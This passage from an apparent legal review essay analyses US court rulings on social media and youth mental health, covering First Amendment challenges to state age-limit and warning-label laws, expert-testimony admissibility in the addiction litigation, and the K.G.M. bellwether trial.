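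This ruling applies Brown's causal test to social media more literally than any other. That approach is sound under strict scrutiny but questionable under intermediate scrutiny, since Turner lets a state act on reasonable predictions without proof of causation. The outcome probably doesn't depend on this point, because the judge's objections to how the law was drawn apply under both standards.

### Ohio: three judges, three answers

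Ohio requires platforms to get a parent's consent before anyone under 16 opens an account. When NetChoice sued, both sides agreed not to call experts and to skip discovery, the stage at which each side can demand the other's documents. The court's evidence on harm was therefore mostly papers that no expert had explained or been cross-examined about.

The trial judge called the law a "breathtakingly blunt instrument" and blocked it in April 2025. The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* on 18 June 2026 and ordered judgment for Ohio. Judges Clay, Batchelder and Ritz each wrote a separate opinion.

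Judge Eric Clay applied strict scrutiny, partly because the law exempts comment sections on established news sites and so favors some subjects over others. He held that the law passed. He acknowledged that much of the evidence showed only correlation but thought it stronger than California's evidence in Brown. He considered it enough that the Surgeon General and other researchers had found a "potentially significant connection" between social media and serious harms such as depression. He relied on a rule, taken from a case about foreign money in Ohio politics, that a state needs less evidence when its concern is "neither novel nor implausible".

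Calvert (2026), in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, objects that Clay dropped Brown's requirement of a direct causal link. This criticism is largely right, because the "potentially significant connection" that Clay accepted is about what California had in Brown. The court in Clay also faulted NetChoice for not showing that other media do the same damage, although under strict scrutiny the state has the burden of proof.

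It is less clear whether Clay was wrong that Ohio's evidence is better. The medical associations asserted causation in 2000, while the Surgeon General mainly said in 2023 that nobody had shown social media to be safe. On the other hand, a rise in depression is more serious than a loud noise. The best support for Clay's view is his colleague Alice Batchelder's opinion, which cites the study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges and the first large deactivation experiment. Neither study covered children under 16, the only people Ohio's law restricts.

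Batchelder discussed the research at length but did not decide the case on it. NetChoice had brought a facial challenge, which attacks a whole law instead of one application of it. Under Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the challenger must show that a law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. Batchelder thought NetChoice had not sorted the unconstitutional applications from the constitutional ones, so it lost regardless of what the studies proved.

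Judge Kevin Ritz dissented. He accepted that social media can harm children and was willing to assume that Ohio's evidence was better than California's. But he called the law "wildly underinclusive", a phrase from Brown, because it lets a child use a platform without limit after a parent consents once. He could not see how that would prevent lost sleep or depression. Clay answered that a parent's awareness reduces the danger by itself, which is plausible for some families, but he cited no study of it.

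Clay and Ritz agreed that strict scrutiny applied, and Clay and Batchelder agreed that Ohio should win. Only Clay held that the evidence satisfied strict scrutiny, so other judges have little reason to treat the decision as settling that point.

In July NetChoice asked the Sixth Circuit to reconsider. By late October it was preparing a petition to the Supreme Court, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026). One encouraging sign for NetChoice is that Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in August 2025 that a similar Mississippi law was probably unconstitutional, although he voted to let the state enforce it for the time being.

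### Florida and California: regulating features

Florida's HB 3, passed in 2024, bars children under 14 from holding accounts on certain platforms and requires parental consent at 14 and 15. It covers platforms that have enough young users, recommend content by algorithm and use at least one "addictive" feature, such as infinite scroll or autoplay. A trial judge blocked the law in June 2025. In November the Eleventh Circuit voted two to one to suspend his order, so Florida can enforce the law while its appeal continues.

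In *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Uthmeier*, Branch (2025) wrote for the majority that Florida's HB 3 was a "targeted law". The *Brief for Amici Curiae States* (2025), filed by other states in support of Florida, argues that regulating sites because users can upload and view posts has nothing to do with the content of those posts. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny and held that the law would probably pass (Media Law Resource Center, *Digital Media*). It reasoned that HB 3 "simply prevents" minors "from creating accounts on platforms that employ addictive features" (quoted in MediaPost, *Florida Can Enforce Social Media Restrictions*). Judge Robin Rosenbaum wrote in dissent that the law "effectively prohibits many minors from speaking at all".

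Defining platforms by their features made Florida's law look neutral about content, which earned it intermediate scrutiny rather than strict scrutiny. It also tied the restriction more closely to the harm the state alleged. Under the easier test, Florida did not need to show the direct causal link that California failed to show in 2011, and there is enough research on compulsive use to make its case credible. Research on individual features is still thin, so the state would struggle to defend the law if the judges who hear the full appeal choose strict scrutiny.

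California's SB 976, also from 2024, regulates features more directly. A platform needs a parent's consent to give a minor a feed that selects posts based on the minor's data, or to send the minor notifications during the night or the school day. A federal trial judge's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) blocked the limits on notifications but not the rule on feeds.

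In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit also refused to block the rule on feeds. The judges would not strike it down for every platform at once, because whether an automated feed is the company's own speech depends on how each platform builds it. But they blocked a requirement to hide the number of likes on posts by default. They considered it content-based, applied strict scrutiny and found that California had less restrictive options. The state had defended both rules by citing the same general concern for children's mental health.

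### The test usually decides the case

The judge's choice of test alone was enough to predict most of these results. Arkansas lost under strict scrutiny, while Florida has so far won under intermediate scrutiny with much the same research. Clay's opinion and the Louisiana ruling are exceptions in opposite directions. The choice of test often depends on details unrelated to mental health, such as Ohio's exemption for news sites.

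A legislature that wants its law to survive in court should probably spend less effort on collecting studies of depression and more on defining platforms by their features, avoiding exemptions based on subject matter, and choosing a restriction that plausibly fixes the problem. Such laws may also be better, but nobody will have shown that they are necessary.

There are good reasons to rule against the state when the evidence of harm is uncertain. Scalia pointed out that Americans had earlier blamed dime novels, films, radio dramas and comic books for corrupting the young. If contested research were enough to restrict speech, a government could find experts to justify restricting almost anything. A mistaken restriction would also be hard to notice, because nobody can count how many conversations it kept teenagers from having.

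The opposing argument is that the demand for proof may be impossible to meet. Researchers have run few trials on minors, and the companies hold the best data. Batchelder noted that many scientists blame the companies' secrecy for gaps in the evidence. It seems unfair for a company to benefit from doubt that it could help resolve. But a state that gets sued can request internal documents in discovery, and Ohio gave up that chance. If the Supreme Court takes the case, it will have to judge the harm on a record that neither side tried very hard to build.

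### Warning labels

Some states have required warnings instead of restricting access. A warning keeps nobody off a platform, but it forces a company to speak, and judges normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that do that.

There is an exception for commercial speech, such as advertisements and product labels. It comes from Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985). Ohio had disciplined a lawyer whose advertisement promised clients that they would owe no fees if they lost, but didn't mention that they might still owe litigation costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome. This is close to the lenient test for ordinary economic laws. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny if the speech is commercial but the message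 is disputed, and strict scrutiny if the speech isn't commercial.

In an earlier stage of the Paxton case, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a statement is "uncontroversial" if its truth is not subject to good-faith scientific or evidentiary dispute and it is not an integral part of a live political or moral debate. Texas had also ordered pornographic sites to display warnings about pornography's health effects. The Fifth Circuit treated the warnings as commercial speech but blocked them, partly because their claims were too controversial. The Supreme Court did not review that part of the decision.

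Scientific disagreement therefore matters more directly for labels than for age limits. A state with 80 percent of the evidence on its side would probably win under intermediate scrutiny. But it could lose access to the more lenient Zauderer test, which is available only for the most settled science, because serious scientists defend the other 20 percent.

The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, but the US Environmental Protection Agency and others disagreed. In 2023, the Ninth Circuit blocked California's cancer warning for glyphosate, including a softer version that described the disagreement.

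### Colorado and Minnesota

Colorado's law required platforms to give users under 18 information, backed by peer-reviewed research, on how social media affects their brain development and health. One way to comply was to display a notice after an hour's use in a day, or whenever a minor was online between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and to repeat it at least every 30 minutes. Platforms faced penalties of up to $20,000 for each violation.

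*Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Martínez, 2025) blocked this part of the law in November 2025, two months before it was due to take effect. Martínez held that the notices were not commercial speech, because they required companies to comment on "issues of significant social, political, and scientific concern", so he applied strict scrutiny rather than the Zauderer standard. He accepted that Colorado had a compelling interest in informing young people. But he found that the state could have delivered the message itself or encouraged companies to do so voluntarily, so he did not have to decide whether the research was sound.

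One of the law's sponsors, Senator Judy Amabile, called it "so benign", according to Colorado Public Radio's *Federal court pauses Colorado law requiring social media warnings for younger users* (2025). The law is milder than an age limit, but even a mild message can violate the compelled-speech rule, because the rule concerns who chooses the message.

Martínez's weaker argument that the notices were not commercial is that platforms had no economic motive to display them, since the notices would discourage use. The same is true of cigarette warnings, which courts treat as commercial speech. His better argument is that selecting and arranging posts is a form of expression, unlike selling cigarettes.

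Minnesota's law is stricter in requiring platforms to show every user a mental health warning at every sign-in, which the user must acknowledge. In its *Brief in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026), the state argues that signing in is a commercial transaction because users exchange their attention and data for the service. It relies on a case in which a federal appeals court let a Maryland county require gun shops to hand out suicide prevention pamphlets with each sale.

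The state's evidence comes largely from a 2024 report by its attorney general. In one internal Meta survey, 8.4 percent of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had seen self-harm content in the past week. In another, about 70 percent of teenage girls said they saw too much content that led them to compare their appearance with others'. Neither figure measures whether the content harmed users. A sponsor of the bill said there was a "direct link" between excessive use and poor mental health, but the state's lawyers describe the data only as "correlating" the two.

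Minnesota's brief quotes Mark Zuckerberg's Senate testimony that most of the scientific evidence does not support a link between social media and harm to young people, and contrasts it with his company's own research. This tactic is sensible if only a good-faith dispute counts, but it can discredit only the companies' doubts. Orben, Odgers and the National Academies committee also doubt the causal claim, and they are not executives who could be accused of hiding what they know.

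In its amended complaint, NetChoice calls the message of Minnesota's warning label "highly controversial" and "the subject of intense scholarly and social debate" (quoted in MediaPost's *NetChoice Presses Court To Block Minnesota Warning Label Law*, 2026). NetChoice (2026) also points out that the state has already issued two very different versions of the label. Hoggard (2026) reports in *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked* that the law was on hold by 1 July. The two sides were still arguing over it in August.

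### Can careful wording save a label?

California and New York have passed warning label laws too. New York's law requires warnings on features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. California's takes effect in January 2027 and requires platforms to show minors a statement, attributed to the Surgeon General, that social media may benefit some young users but is associated with significant mental health harms and has not been proven safe for them.

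A judge who reads each phrase of the label literally might well call it factual. The Surgeon General did issue such a warning, "associated" does not mean "causes", and even the skeptics agree that nobody has proved social media safe. But in the glyphosate case, whose ruling binds federal trial judges in California, naming the cancer agency as the source did not make the warning uncontroversial. The companies will probably attack the word "significant", since the associations Orben found were tiny, and argue that teenagers will take the label to mean that Instagram causes depression.

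A state could avoid that objection by adding that researchers disagree about whether social media causes the harm and how large the harm is. The label would then be accurate but much weaker as a warning, and it might still fail in court, as the softer glyphosate label did.

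## Admitting the experts on causation

Before jurors in an injury case hear a scientist testify that a product can cause a disease, a judge has to decide whether the scientist's method is reliable enough. Lawyers call this gatekeeping. When many people sue over the same product, it can be the most important decision in the dispute, because plaintiffs who lose their experts on general causation usually lose every case at once. Divided research makes it hard for a state to defend a law under strict scrutiny, but it is much less of a problem for plaintiffs trying to get their experts admitted, because the judge doesn't have to decide which scientists are right.

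Many young people and parents have sued the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube in California's state courts, which gathered the suits before Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles Superior Court. The plaintiffs named eleven experts on general causation, and the companies asked Kuhl to exclude all of them. Her 87-page ruling of 22 September 2025, *Social Media Cases* (2025), let ten testify. Bronstad (2025), in *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs’ Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases*, called the ruling a big win for the plaintiffs before the first bellwether trial, a test case that shows how similar claims may fare.

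### Sargon, Garner and Onglyza

Kuhl applied the standard from Sargon v. University of Southern California (2012), in which the California Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of an expert who had projected that a small dental implant company lost as much as $1 billion in profits. Under Sargon, a judge excludes an opinion if it relies on material that experts in the field may not reasonably use, if that material doesn't support it, or if it is speculative. The judge examines the expert's method and logic, not the conclusion, and "does not resolve scientific controversies".

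Two later appeals largely determine how much support an expert's opinion needs. In Garner v. BNSF Railway (2024), a son blamed diesel exhaust at work for his father's death from non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. The trial judge excluded three experts, one of them because no study linked the exhaust to that cancer. The appeal court reversed. It held that studies show only associations and that inferring a cause from them is a matter of informed judgment. An expert may draw that inference even if no published study reaches the same conclusion, the court reasoned, because otherwise the first victims of a new hazard could never win. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had not found a link either, but the court held that an expert may disagree with an agency.

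Garner set a low bar for admitting experts. One of the excluded experts, Dr. Salmon, had estimated that the father's exposure would cause between 2,864 and 3,875 extra cancers per million people, and concluded that it was more likely than not a cause of the father's lymphoma. About 2 percent of Americans, or 20,000 per million, get non-Hodgkin's lymphoma at some point. Even if every extra cancer were a lymphoma, the formula for the probability of causation would give at most 3,875 ÷ 23,875, or 16 percent, and "more likely than not" means more than 50 percent. Dr. Salmon may have had other reasons for his opinion, but his estimate does not support it, and the court still left the matter to a jury.

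The companies relied on Onglyza Product Cases (2023), in which the appeal court upheld the exclusion of the plaintiffs' expert, who had testified that a diabetes drug caused heart failure. He relied on a single randomized trial, and the trial's report had warned that the result might be a false positive because so many outcomes were tested. The expert admitted that it "could have been chance". He disregarded studies of patients that found no link, but used animal studies he was not qualified to interpret. The court also found flaws in how he applied six of the nine Bradford Hill considerations.

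A randomized trial is better evidence than most of the research on social media, so study quality alone cannot explain why Onglyza and Garner had different outcomes. The diabetes expert went wrong by treating one doubtful result as conclusive and ignoring most of the contrary evidence. California courts are much less likely to exclude an expert who surveys a large, mixed literature and explains how the studies fit together, even if every study is weak.

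### What Kuhl excluded

Kuhl entirely excluded only one expert, Lotte Rubaek, a Danish psychologist who treats young people who harm themselves and who sat on a Meta advisory panel on suicide and self-injury. Rubaek had written no expert report and had not reviewed the literature systematically. Kuhl held that treating patients might qualify Rubaek to say what contributed to one patient's self-harm, but not whether notifications cause self-harm in general.

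Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety engineer who spent years measuring this, may testify that endless scroll, likes and notifications encourage excessive use, but not, as an expert, that excessive use causes depression. Kuhl also stopped two experts from testifying about what the companies intended or should have known, and barred Eva Telzer, a neuroscientist at the University of North Carolina, from relying directly on unpublished work if she had withheld the data.

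The companies hurt their case by misdescribing evidence. They quoted Telzer as saying something in a YouTube video that she does not say in it. Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist, testified that people get addicted to videos on a platform designed to be addictive, and that the content matters less. The companies claimed she had conceded that people could become addicted to pimple-popping videos. Kuhl wrote more than once that such errors did not inspire confidence in the companies' other criticisms.

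### Goldfield's review

Gary Goldfield, a co-author of the trial that limited distressed young people's social media use, gave the plaintiffs one of their broadest opinions. He limited his main review to meta-analyses from the previous five years, arguing that pooled results are less open to bias than a reviewer's summary. He then applied Hill's nine considerations to the evidence and concluded that the platforms cause or contribute to mental health harms in children and youth.

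The companies objected most strongly that Goldfield's analysis was "transdiagnostic", meaning it combined depression, anxiety, eating disorders and other conditions instead of judging each separately. It also combined the platforms. Kuhl replied that the plaintiffs allege a wide range of harms, and that the companies had not shown that psychiatrists always study such conditions separately. She had seen no evidence that the platforms differed enough to make studying them together unscientific. If Goldfield's analysis did not show that Snapchat can cause an eating disorder, Snap could argue at trial that the plaintiffs had failed to prove it.

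That answer is reasonable for depression and anxiety, which often occur together, but not fully convincing even there. The five-year study of American adolescents linked compulsive use to depression and anxiety in different ways, and combining the two would hide that difference.

Goldfield had also left one of his own studies and the National Academies' report out of his review. The plaintiffs explained that his study was not a meta-analysis, and he testified that he had read the National Academies' report and disagreed with it. Kuhl held that an expert does not have to include every contrary opinion. She could have added that the report's conclusion was about the population as a whole, while she defined general causation as the capacity to harm people in general or "some subset" of them.

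The weakest part of Goldfield's report may be the neuroscience. He cited a 2023 study by Maza, Telzer and others. It found that teenagers who often checked social media went on to show stronger responses in the brain's reward regions when they expected likes or other feedback. Telzer had told the *New York Times* about the study, "We can't make causal claims that social media is changing the brain." Kuhl read the remark as applying to that study alone. Goldfield conceded that the research was at an early stage, and that journals may be less likely to publish brain-scan studies that find nothing wrong.

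The companies pointed out that Goldfield had not done a Bradford Hill analysis since graduate school, and that many of his sources were short or relied on teenagers' own reports of their use. Kuhl rejected these as grounds for excluding him. She reasoned that every study has limitations and that the companies could ask him about them in front of the jury.

### Twenge's nine out of nine

The psychologist Jean Twenge relied on trends, correlations, studies that follow the same teenagers over time, and experiments. She found that depression and loneliness rose with social media use, that no rival explanation fits the timing nearly as well, and that people assigned to cut back for two weeks or more became less depressed. She concluded that the evidence meets all nine of Hill's considerations for judging causation.

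Twenge had never done an analysis using Hill's considerations before the litigation and had learned of the method from a blog post by Lembke. Kuhl thought that a researcher qualified to study social media's effects was also qualified to apply Hill's considerations to those effects.

The companies also complained that Twenge never explained how much weight she gave each consideration. In Onglyza, the lack of weighting helped get the expert excluded, because the judge had rejected his reasoning on six considerations and couldn't tell whether his opinion still held without them. Kuhl saw no such problem with Twenge, because Twenge found that all nine considerations supported her opinion and the companies had not shown her method to be unreliable on any of them.

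This is logical, but it has the odd result that an expert who admits two of the nine considerations weigh against causation has to explain why the other seven outweigh them, while an expert who claims all nine doesn't. A judge should be a little suspicious of an expert who claims all nine. Specificity, for example, is hard to claim for an exposure that Twenge links to depression, loneliness, self-harm, suicide and general unhappiness. Hill didn't require specificity, so Twenge could have conceded it without much damage to her argument.

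The companies argued less successfully that Twenge had ignored contrary research. Their main example was Orben and Przybylski's reanalysis of the surveys, which she had discussed in her report. She noted that it covered much besides social media, and that its result for social media alone was in the direction she expected. Whether so small a correlation matters is the kind of dispute that juries decide under Sargon.

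### Can anyone separate design from content?

The hardest objection applied to every expert. Nearly all the research measures the effects of posts and design features together, but Section 230 bars liability for harm from the posts. The companies argued that a jury may not lawfully use the opinion of an expert who cannot separate the two.

The companies had good evidence that the experts could not separate the effects of features from those of content. Asked under oath for a study in which two groups saw the same posts through different features, Kara Bagot, a child psychiatrist, could not name one. Dimitri Christakis, a pediatrician and editor of *JAMA Pediatrics*, had written in a 2019 editorial that "content drives any observed effects". Kuhl replied that Christakis had been criticizing studies that measure only time spent, and that the sentence did not conflict with his view that features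 also cause harm.

She first answered that the companies had the law wrong. Section 230 bars claims that hold a company liable for publishing a post or failing to remove it, but it does not bar every claim in which a post was a but-for cause of the harm. A plaintiff can win if negligent design was a substantial factor in drawing her into harmful use, even if an app with no content would not have harmed her. This reading is sensible because nobody would use an empty app, and the companies' reading would protect almost any design.

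Kuhl's second answer was that jurors, rather than experts, must separate the effects of design from those of content in a particular plaintiff's case. A general causation expert need only testify that design can cause harm, even if content can too. Kuhl compared this with a woman who becomes depressed after an unlawful firing while she is also getting divorced. Courts trust jurors to decide how much of the depression came from the firing.

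The comparison makes the task look easier than it is. Jurors know people who have been through a firing or a divorce without the other, but none knows a teenager who has had endless scroll without any posts, so they cannot tell from experience how she would have felt. Kuhl acknowledged that it "may not be an easy task". If no expert can help, jurors will probably rely on the plaintiff's own account and the companies' documents.

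Her third answer was that many of the studies found harm whatever the participants were looking at. In her view, this "tends to suggest" that the harm comes from the platforms' universal design features rather than from particular content.

This inference is mistaken, because leaving content unmeasured does not hold it constant. Suppose researchers find more liver disease among people who spend more evenings in bars, but never record what anyone drank. They have found harm "regardless of" the drinks, even though alcohol caused it. Similarly, suppose 200 of 1,000 heavy users get feeds full of diet and self-harm posts that worsen their mood by 0.5 standard deviations (SD), and the other 800 are unaffected. The average effect is 0.1 SD. Researchers who didn't record content would report that average as the effect of social media, although only the 200 were harmed, and only by what they saw.

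To show that design causes the harm, researchers would have to find similar harm from very different kinds of posts, or change the features while keeping the posts the same. Platforms could do the second in their own tests.

The plaintiffs have a better argument, which needs only Kuhl's first answer. They can claim that design causes compulsive use and that compulsive use causes harm. The first step is fairly easy to test, and Béjar's testimony and the companies' usage data bear directly on it. Posts may contribute to the harm without defeating the claim, and they hardly matter to some harms, such as lost sleep. Kuhl could therefore admit the experts without her third answer, although a jury that accepts that answer may give the experts' studies too much weight.

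Techdirt argues that this approach relabels editorial decisions about other people's posts as defective design, and so removes most of Section 230's protection without repealing it. The objection has some force against claims over recommendation algorithms, which choose posts, but much less against claims that a company made accounts hard to delete.

### The federal cases

Similar suits in federal courts went to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, California, as a multidistrict litigation (MDL), which gathers related cases before one judge for pretrial work. The companies wanted her to rule on general causation early. They argued that causation was an issue in every claim, that the plaintiffs' studies were inconsistent and "cherrypicked", and that settling the issue before the other pretrial disputes would be more efficient. If they won, they could end the personal injury cases without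 a trial.

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Case Management Order No. 8* (2024), issued in January, Gonzalez Rogers refused the companies' request for an early ruling on the experts. She was not persuaded that expert testimony would decide the cases, because the plaintiffs also relied on the companies' own documents, some of which assessed a link between product use and addictive tendencies in young users. She added that the companies were not asking for a decision within the next couple of months, so it was unclear what an "early" ruling would achieve.

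Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony in federal court, and its wording became stricter in December 2023. It now expressly requires the side offering an expert to show that the testimony is more likely than not based on sufficient facts and a reliable application of reliable methods. The committee that amended the rule thought too many judges were letting juries decide whether an expert's testimony had a sound basis. The rule does not require proof that the expert's opinion is true, so a judge who thinks there is only a 40 percent chance that social media causes depression should still admit an expert whose testimony meets this standard.

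Gonzalez Rogers also distinguished more finely than Kuhl between claims that are allowed and claims that are barred. She considered each alleged defect separately, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists the results. Plaintiffs may sue over weak age checks and parental controls, the lack of optional time limits, obstacles to deleting an account, appearance filters and poor systems for reporting child abuse images. They may not sue over endless feeds, addictive algorithms, the timing of notifications about other people's posts, or the failure to block use late at night.

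This is a problem for the experts, because the barred features include several that they blame most. Someone who quits Instagram for six weeks gets away from the endless feed and the algorithm as well as the inadequate parental controls, and no experiment shows how much of any benefit comes from avoiding the inadequate controls. In December 2025 the companies argued that the plaintiffs' experts "fail to account" for these feature-by-feature rulings, according to MLex's *Social media companies argue for excluding experts in US social media suit* (2025). This argument is stronger than the general one Kuhl rejected, because even if design can be a basis for liability, the experts would need evidence about the features that are not barred.

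At a hearing in January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers signaled that a jury should probably resolve the disputes over causation and Section 230, according to Daily Journal's *US judge skeptical of both sides in social media addiction MDL* (2026). In February she refused to end the first school district's case before trial. Applying Kentucky law, which lets jurors infer a cause from circumstantial evidence if that cause is probable and not merely possible, she found enough evidence that the defects the plaintiffs were permitted to sue over on each platform lead to compulsive and harmful use. She also admitted much of the plaintiffs' general causation testimony, according to *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026), a critique by the defense firm Hollingsworth LLP.

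On 30 March she granted the school district's motion to exclude three opinions offered by two of the companies' experts, but allowed some testimony about content, according to Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026). The article's opening overstates the ruling by reporting that the companies could not present expert testimony that social media isn't harmful for children. The docket of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California for that day lists a pretrial order on several motions about what jurors could hear. Excluding the three opinions does not stop other defense experts from disputing causation, or the companies' lawyers from cross-examining the plaintiffs' experts.

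### Why experts failed in other cases

In other cases, federal judges have kept juries from hearing contested science about children's brains. Families sued over acetaminophen, the painkiller in Tylenol, claiming that its use in pregnancy caused autism and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In December 2023 Judge Denise Cote in New York excluded their general causation experts. The experts had analyzed autism, ADHD and other developmental disorders together, which in her view "obscured instead of informing" the inquiry, though one had also assessed the disorders separately. Plaintiffs also had causation experts excluded in litigation over heavy metals in baby food, which involved claims about autism and ADHD too.

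The companies in Los Angeles cited the acetaminophen ruling against Goldfield and Ramin Mojtabai, a psychiatrist at Tulane University who had also assessed many harms together. Kuhl replied that the New York plaintiffs claimed only two disorders, which are distinct, and that few studies connected either with the drug. Kuhl added that Cote had found many other faults in the experts' work. The ruling also applied federal law, which did not bind Kuhl.

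Gonzalez Rogers also applied Rule 702, so federal law cannot be the whole explanation. The evidence differs more. Researchers can ask people to give up Instagram for a month and measure their mood, and have run dozens of such experiments, though mostly on adults. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on pregnant women and followed their children until doctors could diagnose autism. Autism is also strongly heritable, so a mother's genes could affect both her health in pregnancy and her child's risk. Plaintiffs in the baby food cases face a further difficulty, because children also take in the same metals from other food and water.

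The injuries also differ. A jury can't decide by common sense whether a drug caused autism, but California jurors may award damages for emotional distress without expert testimony. *Calif. judge questions expert testimony in social media addiction litigation* (Yuan, 2025) reports that Kuhl asked, at the hearing before her ruling, whether the claims had to rest on psychiatrists' opinions at all, rather than on individual experiences. A judge who sees the experts as one source of evidence among several has less reason to exclude them.

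Even so, part of the difference probably comes from how closely each judge examined the experts' methods. Cote treated inconsistencies in an expert's methods as reasons to exclude testimony, while Kuhl left many comparable complaints to cross-examination. Christakis, for example, cited a survey in which frequent social media use was associated with a 35 percent higher risk of persistent sadness, but he acknowledged that sadness might lead to more use. Even if the whole association is causal, the formula for the probability of causation gives only a 26 percent chance that a frequent user's sadness was caused by social media. Kuhl did not need a doubled risk to admit testimony on general causation, but a stricter judge might have asked more about how Christakis ruled out the possibility that sadness led to more use.

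### Should the judges have been stricter?

Hollingsworth LLP argues in an article that the federal ruling is the kind of mistake the 2023 amendment was supposed to stop. It contrasts the ruling with decisions about Sig Sauer and the blood pressure drug valsartan, in which judges excluded experts after checking whether their methods supported their specific opinions. The firm defends companies, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But its main complaint is fair, because if no study isolates the features a plaintiff may sue over, cross-examination cannot make up for the lack of one.

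Other defense lawyers focus on addiction. Law360's *Courts Must Stick to the Science on Digital Addiction Claims* stresses that the DSM, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, does not list social media addiction, but admits that courts have differed on whether this is enough to exclude an expert. Kuhl held that it is not enough. Lembke's criteria closely follow the DSM's for drug and alcohol disorders, such as loss of control and continued use despite harm. An official diagnosis would make the concept more credible, but a boy who cannot stop scrolling and is failing at school has a problem even without one.

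The traditional argument for admitting such testimony is that cross-examination exposes weak science. Telzer testified that experiments and studies over time now "confidently" show a causal link with depression, but a 2025 paper she wrote with four colleagues called the associations with well-being "inconclusive". A competent lawyer can use that paper to challenge her testimony effectively before a jury. The companies can also call their own scientists, within limits. Before the second California trial, Kuhl barred part of a late expert analysis from Snap because the plaintiff could not fairly respond in time, according to Daily Journal's *Judge narrows expert testimony ahead of second social media bellwether trial*.

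The defense works less well when thousands of claims are pending, because a company may settle them whatever it thinks of the science, and few of the plaintiffs' experts would then face cross-examination at trial. The first California jury to hear this kind of evidence awarded $6 million, and the trial judge let the award stand, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports. If 2,000 similar plaintiffs each had a one in four chance of winning that much, the expected cost would be $3 billion.

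But stricter gatekeeping also carries a risk, because a judge who wrongly excludes the experts can end every case before the jury sees the companies' documents, which may contain better evidence on design than anything in the journals. Kuhl was probably right to let the experts testify, given how little California law requires, but her inference from "regardless of content" to design deserved much more skepticism.

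## The K.G.M. trial in Los Angeles

A young woman from Chico, California, identified as K.G.M. in court papers and Kaley in news reports, was the first person to take social media companies to a jury verdict over addiction. According to LAist's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11 (other reports say 9). She was 20 when the trial ended. She blamed the platforms for depression, anxiety and body dysmorphia, a preoccupation with slight or imagined flaws in one's appearance. Judge Kuhl had already admitted the experts on general causation, so the trial was mostly about specific causation, or whether the platforms had harmed her.

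### Why the case went to a jury

K.G.M. sued Meta, Google's YouTube, TikTok and Snap. All four asked for summary judgment, which ends a claim before trial if the evidence leaves no factual dispute for a jury to resolve. Kuhl denied the requests on 5 November 2025 (Los Angeles Superior Court, *Minute Order*, 2025).

Kuhl relied heavily on K.G.M.'s sworn testimony that infinite scroll on Instagram harmed her, that YouTube's autoplay contributed to her addiction, and that TikTok's endless scrolling made her lose sleep. Meta did not object to the testimony about infinite scroll. The child psychiatrist Kara Bagot gave the opinion that such features can cause the kinds of harm K.G.M. described. Kuhl agreed with Google that causation in the case was complex, and held that this was a reason to let a jury decide the question.

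K.G.M. is a good witness on whether she scrolled for longer than she intended, for example whether she was still watching at two after meaning to stop at midnight. She is much less able to say whether the scrolling made her depressed, because she cannot know how she would have felt without it.

Kuhl's reasoning is weakest on Snap, which had pointed to many other documented causes of K.G.M.'s problems. Kuhl held that a jury could conclude that Snapchat's features had harmed K.G.M. because she used the app and an expert thought its features could cause such harms. By that reasoning, any depressed teenager with an account could get to trial once a judge had admitted an expert on general causation. In Jones v. Ortho Pharmaceutical (1985), a cancer case, a California appeals court held that a plaintiff must show that a cause is probable, not merely possible. The rulings on Instagram, YouTube and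 TikTok are easier to defend, because K.G.M. had described what particular features did to her.

Meta also asked for separate rulings on 20 injuries, features and warnings. Kuhl held that California procedure lets a judge dispose of a whole claim before trial, but not part of one. The Los Angeles jurors therefore did not get a list of permitted and barred features like the one Judge Gonzalez Rogers drew up in the federal litigation.

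K.G.M. also claimed that the companies should have warned her. They answered that a warning would have made no difference because she had not even read their terms of service. Kuhl noted that the plaintiffs' expert on warnings called for large, prominent warnings. K.G.M.'s mother had testified that she first learned of the dangers from *60 Minutes*, and that she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known earlier. Her testimony is weak evidence of what a warning would have achieved a decade ago, since most parents in her position would probably say the same, but it was enough to create a dispute for the jury.

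Snap and TikTok settled with K.G.M. shortly before the trial. Her lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, said at the time that there was "no dialogue for settlement" with Google or Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial*.

### The evidence about one person

K.G.M. told the jury that she used to run to the bathroom at school to check how many likes her posts had. She found it hard to concentrate in class, withdrew from friends and family, and constantly compared herself with other people. She also used beauty filters. Lanier and his associates held up a 35-foot collage of selfies she had posted on Instagram, many of them filtered, while he questioned Mark Zuckerberg.

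This is good evidence that K.G.M. used Instagram compulsively, but it does not all fit her legal theory, because likes come from other users. An opinion piece on Fox News quotes her as saying that without her phone she "couldn't see who was liking my stuff", and argues that her compulsion was therefore about content. In her November ruling, Kuhl had told Snap that the plaintiffs were basing liability on notifications that affect how long people stay, not on the display of likes. A juror could reasonably infer from the trips to the bathroom that Instagram's design had trained K.G.M. to keep checking, but her testimony alone could not confirm it.

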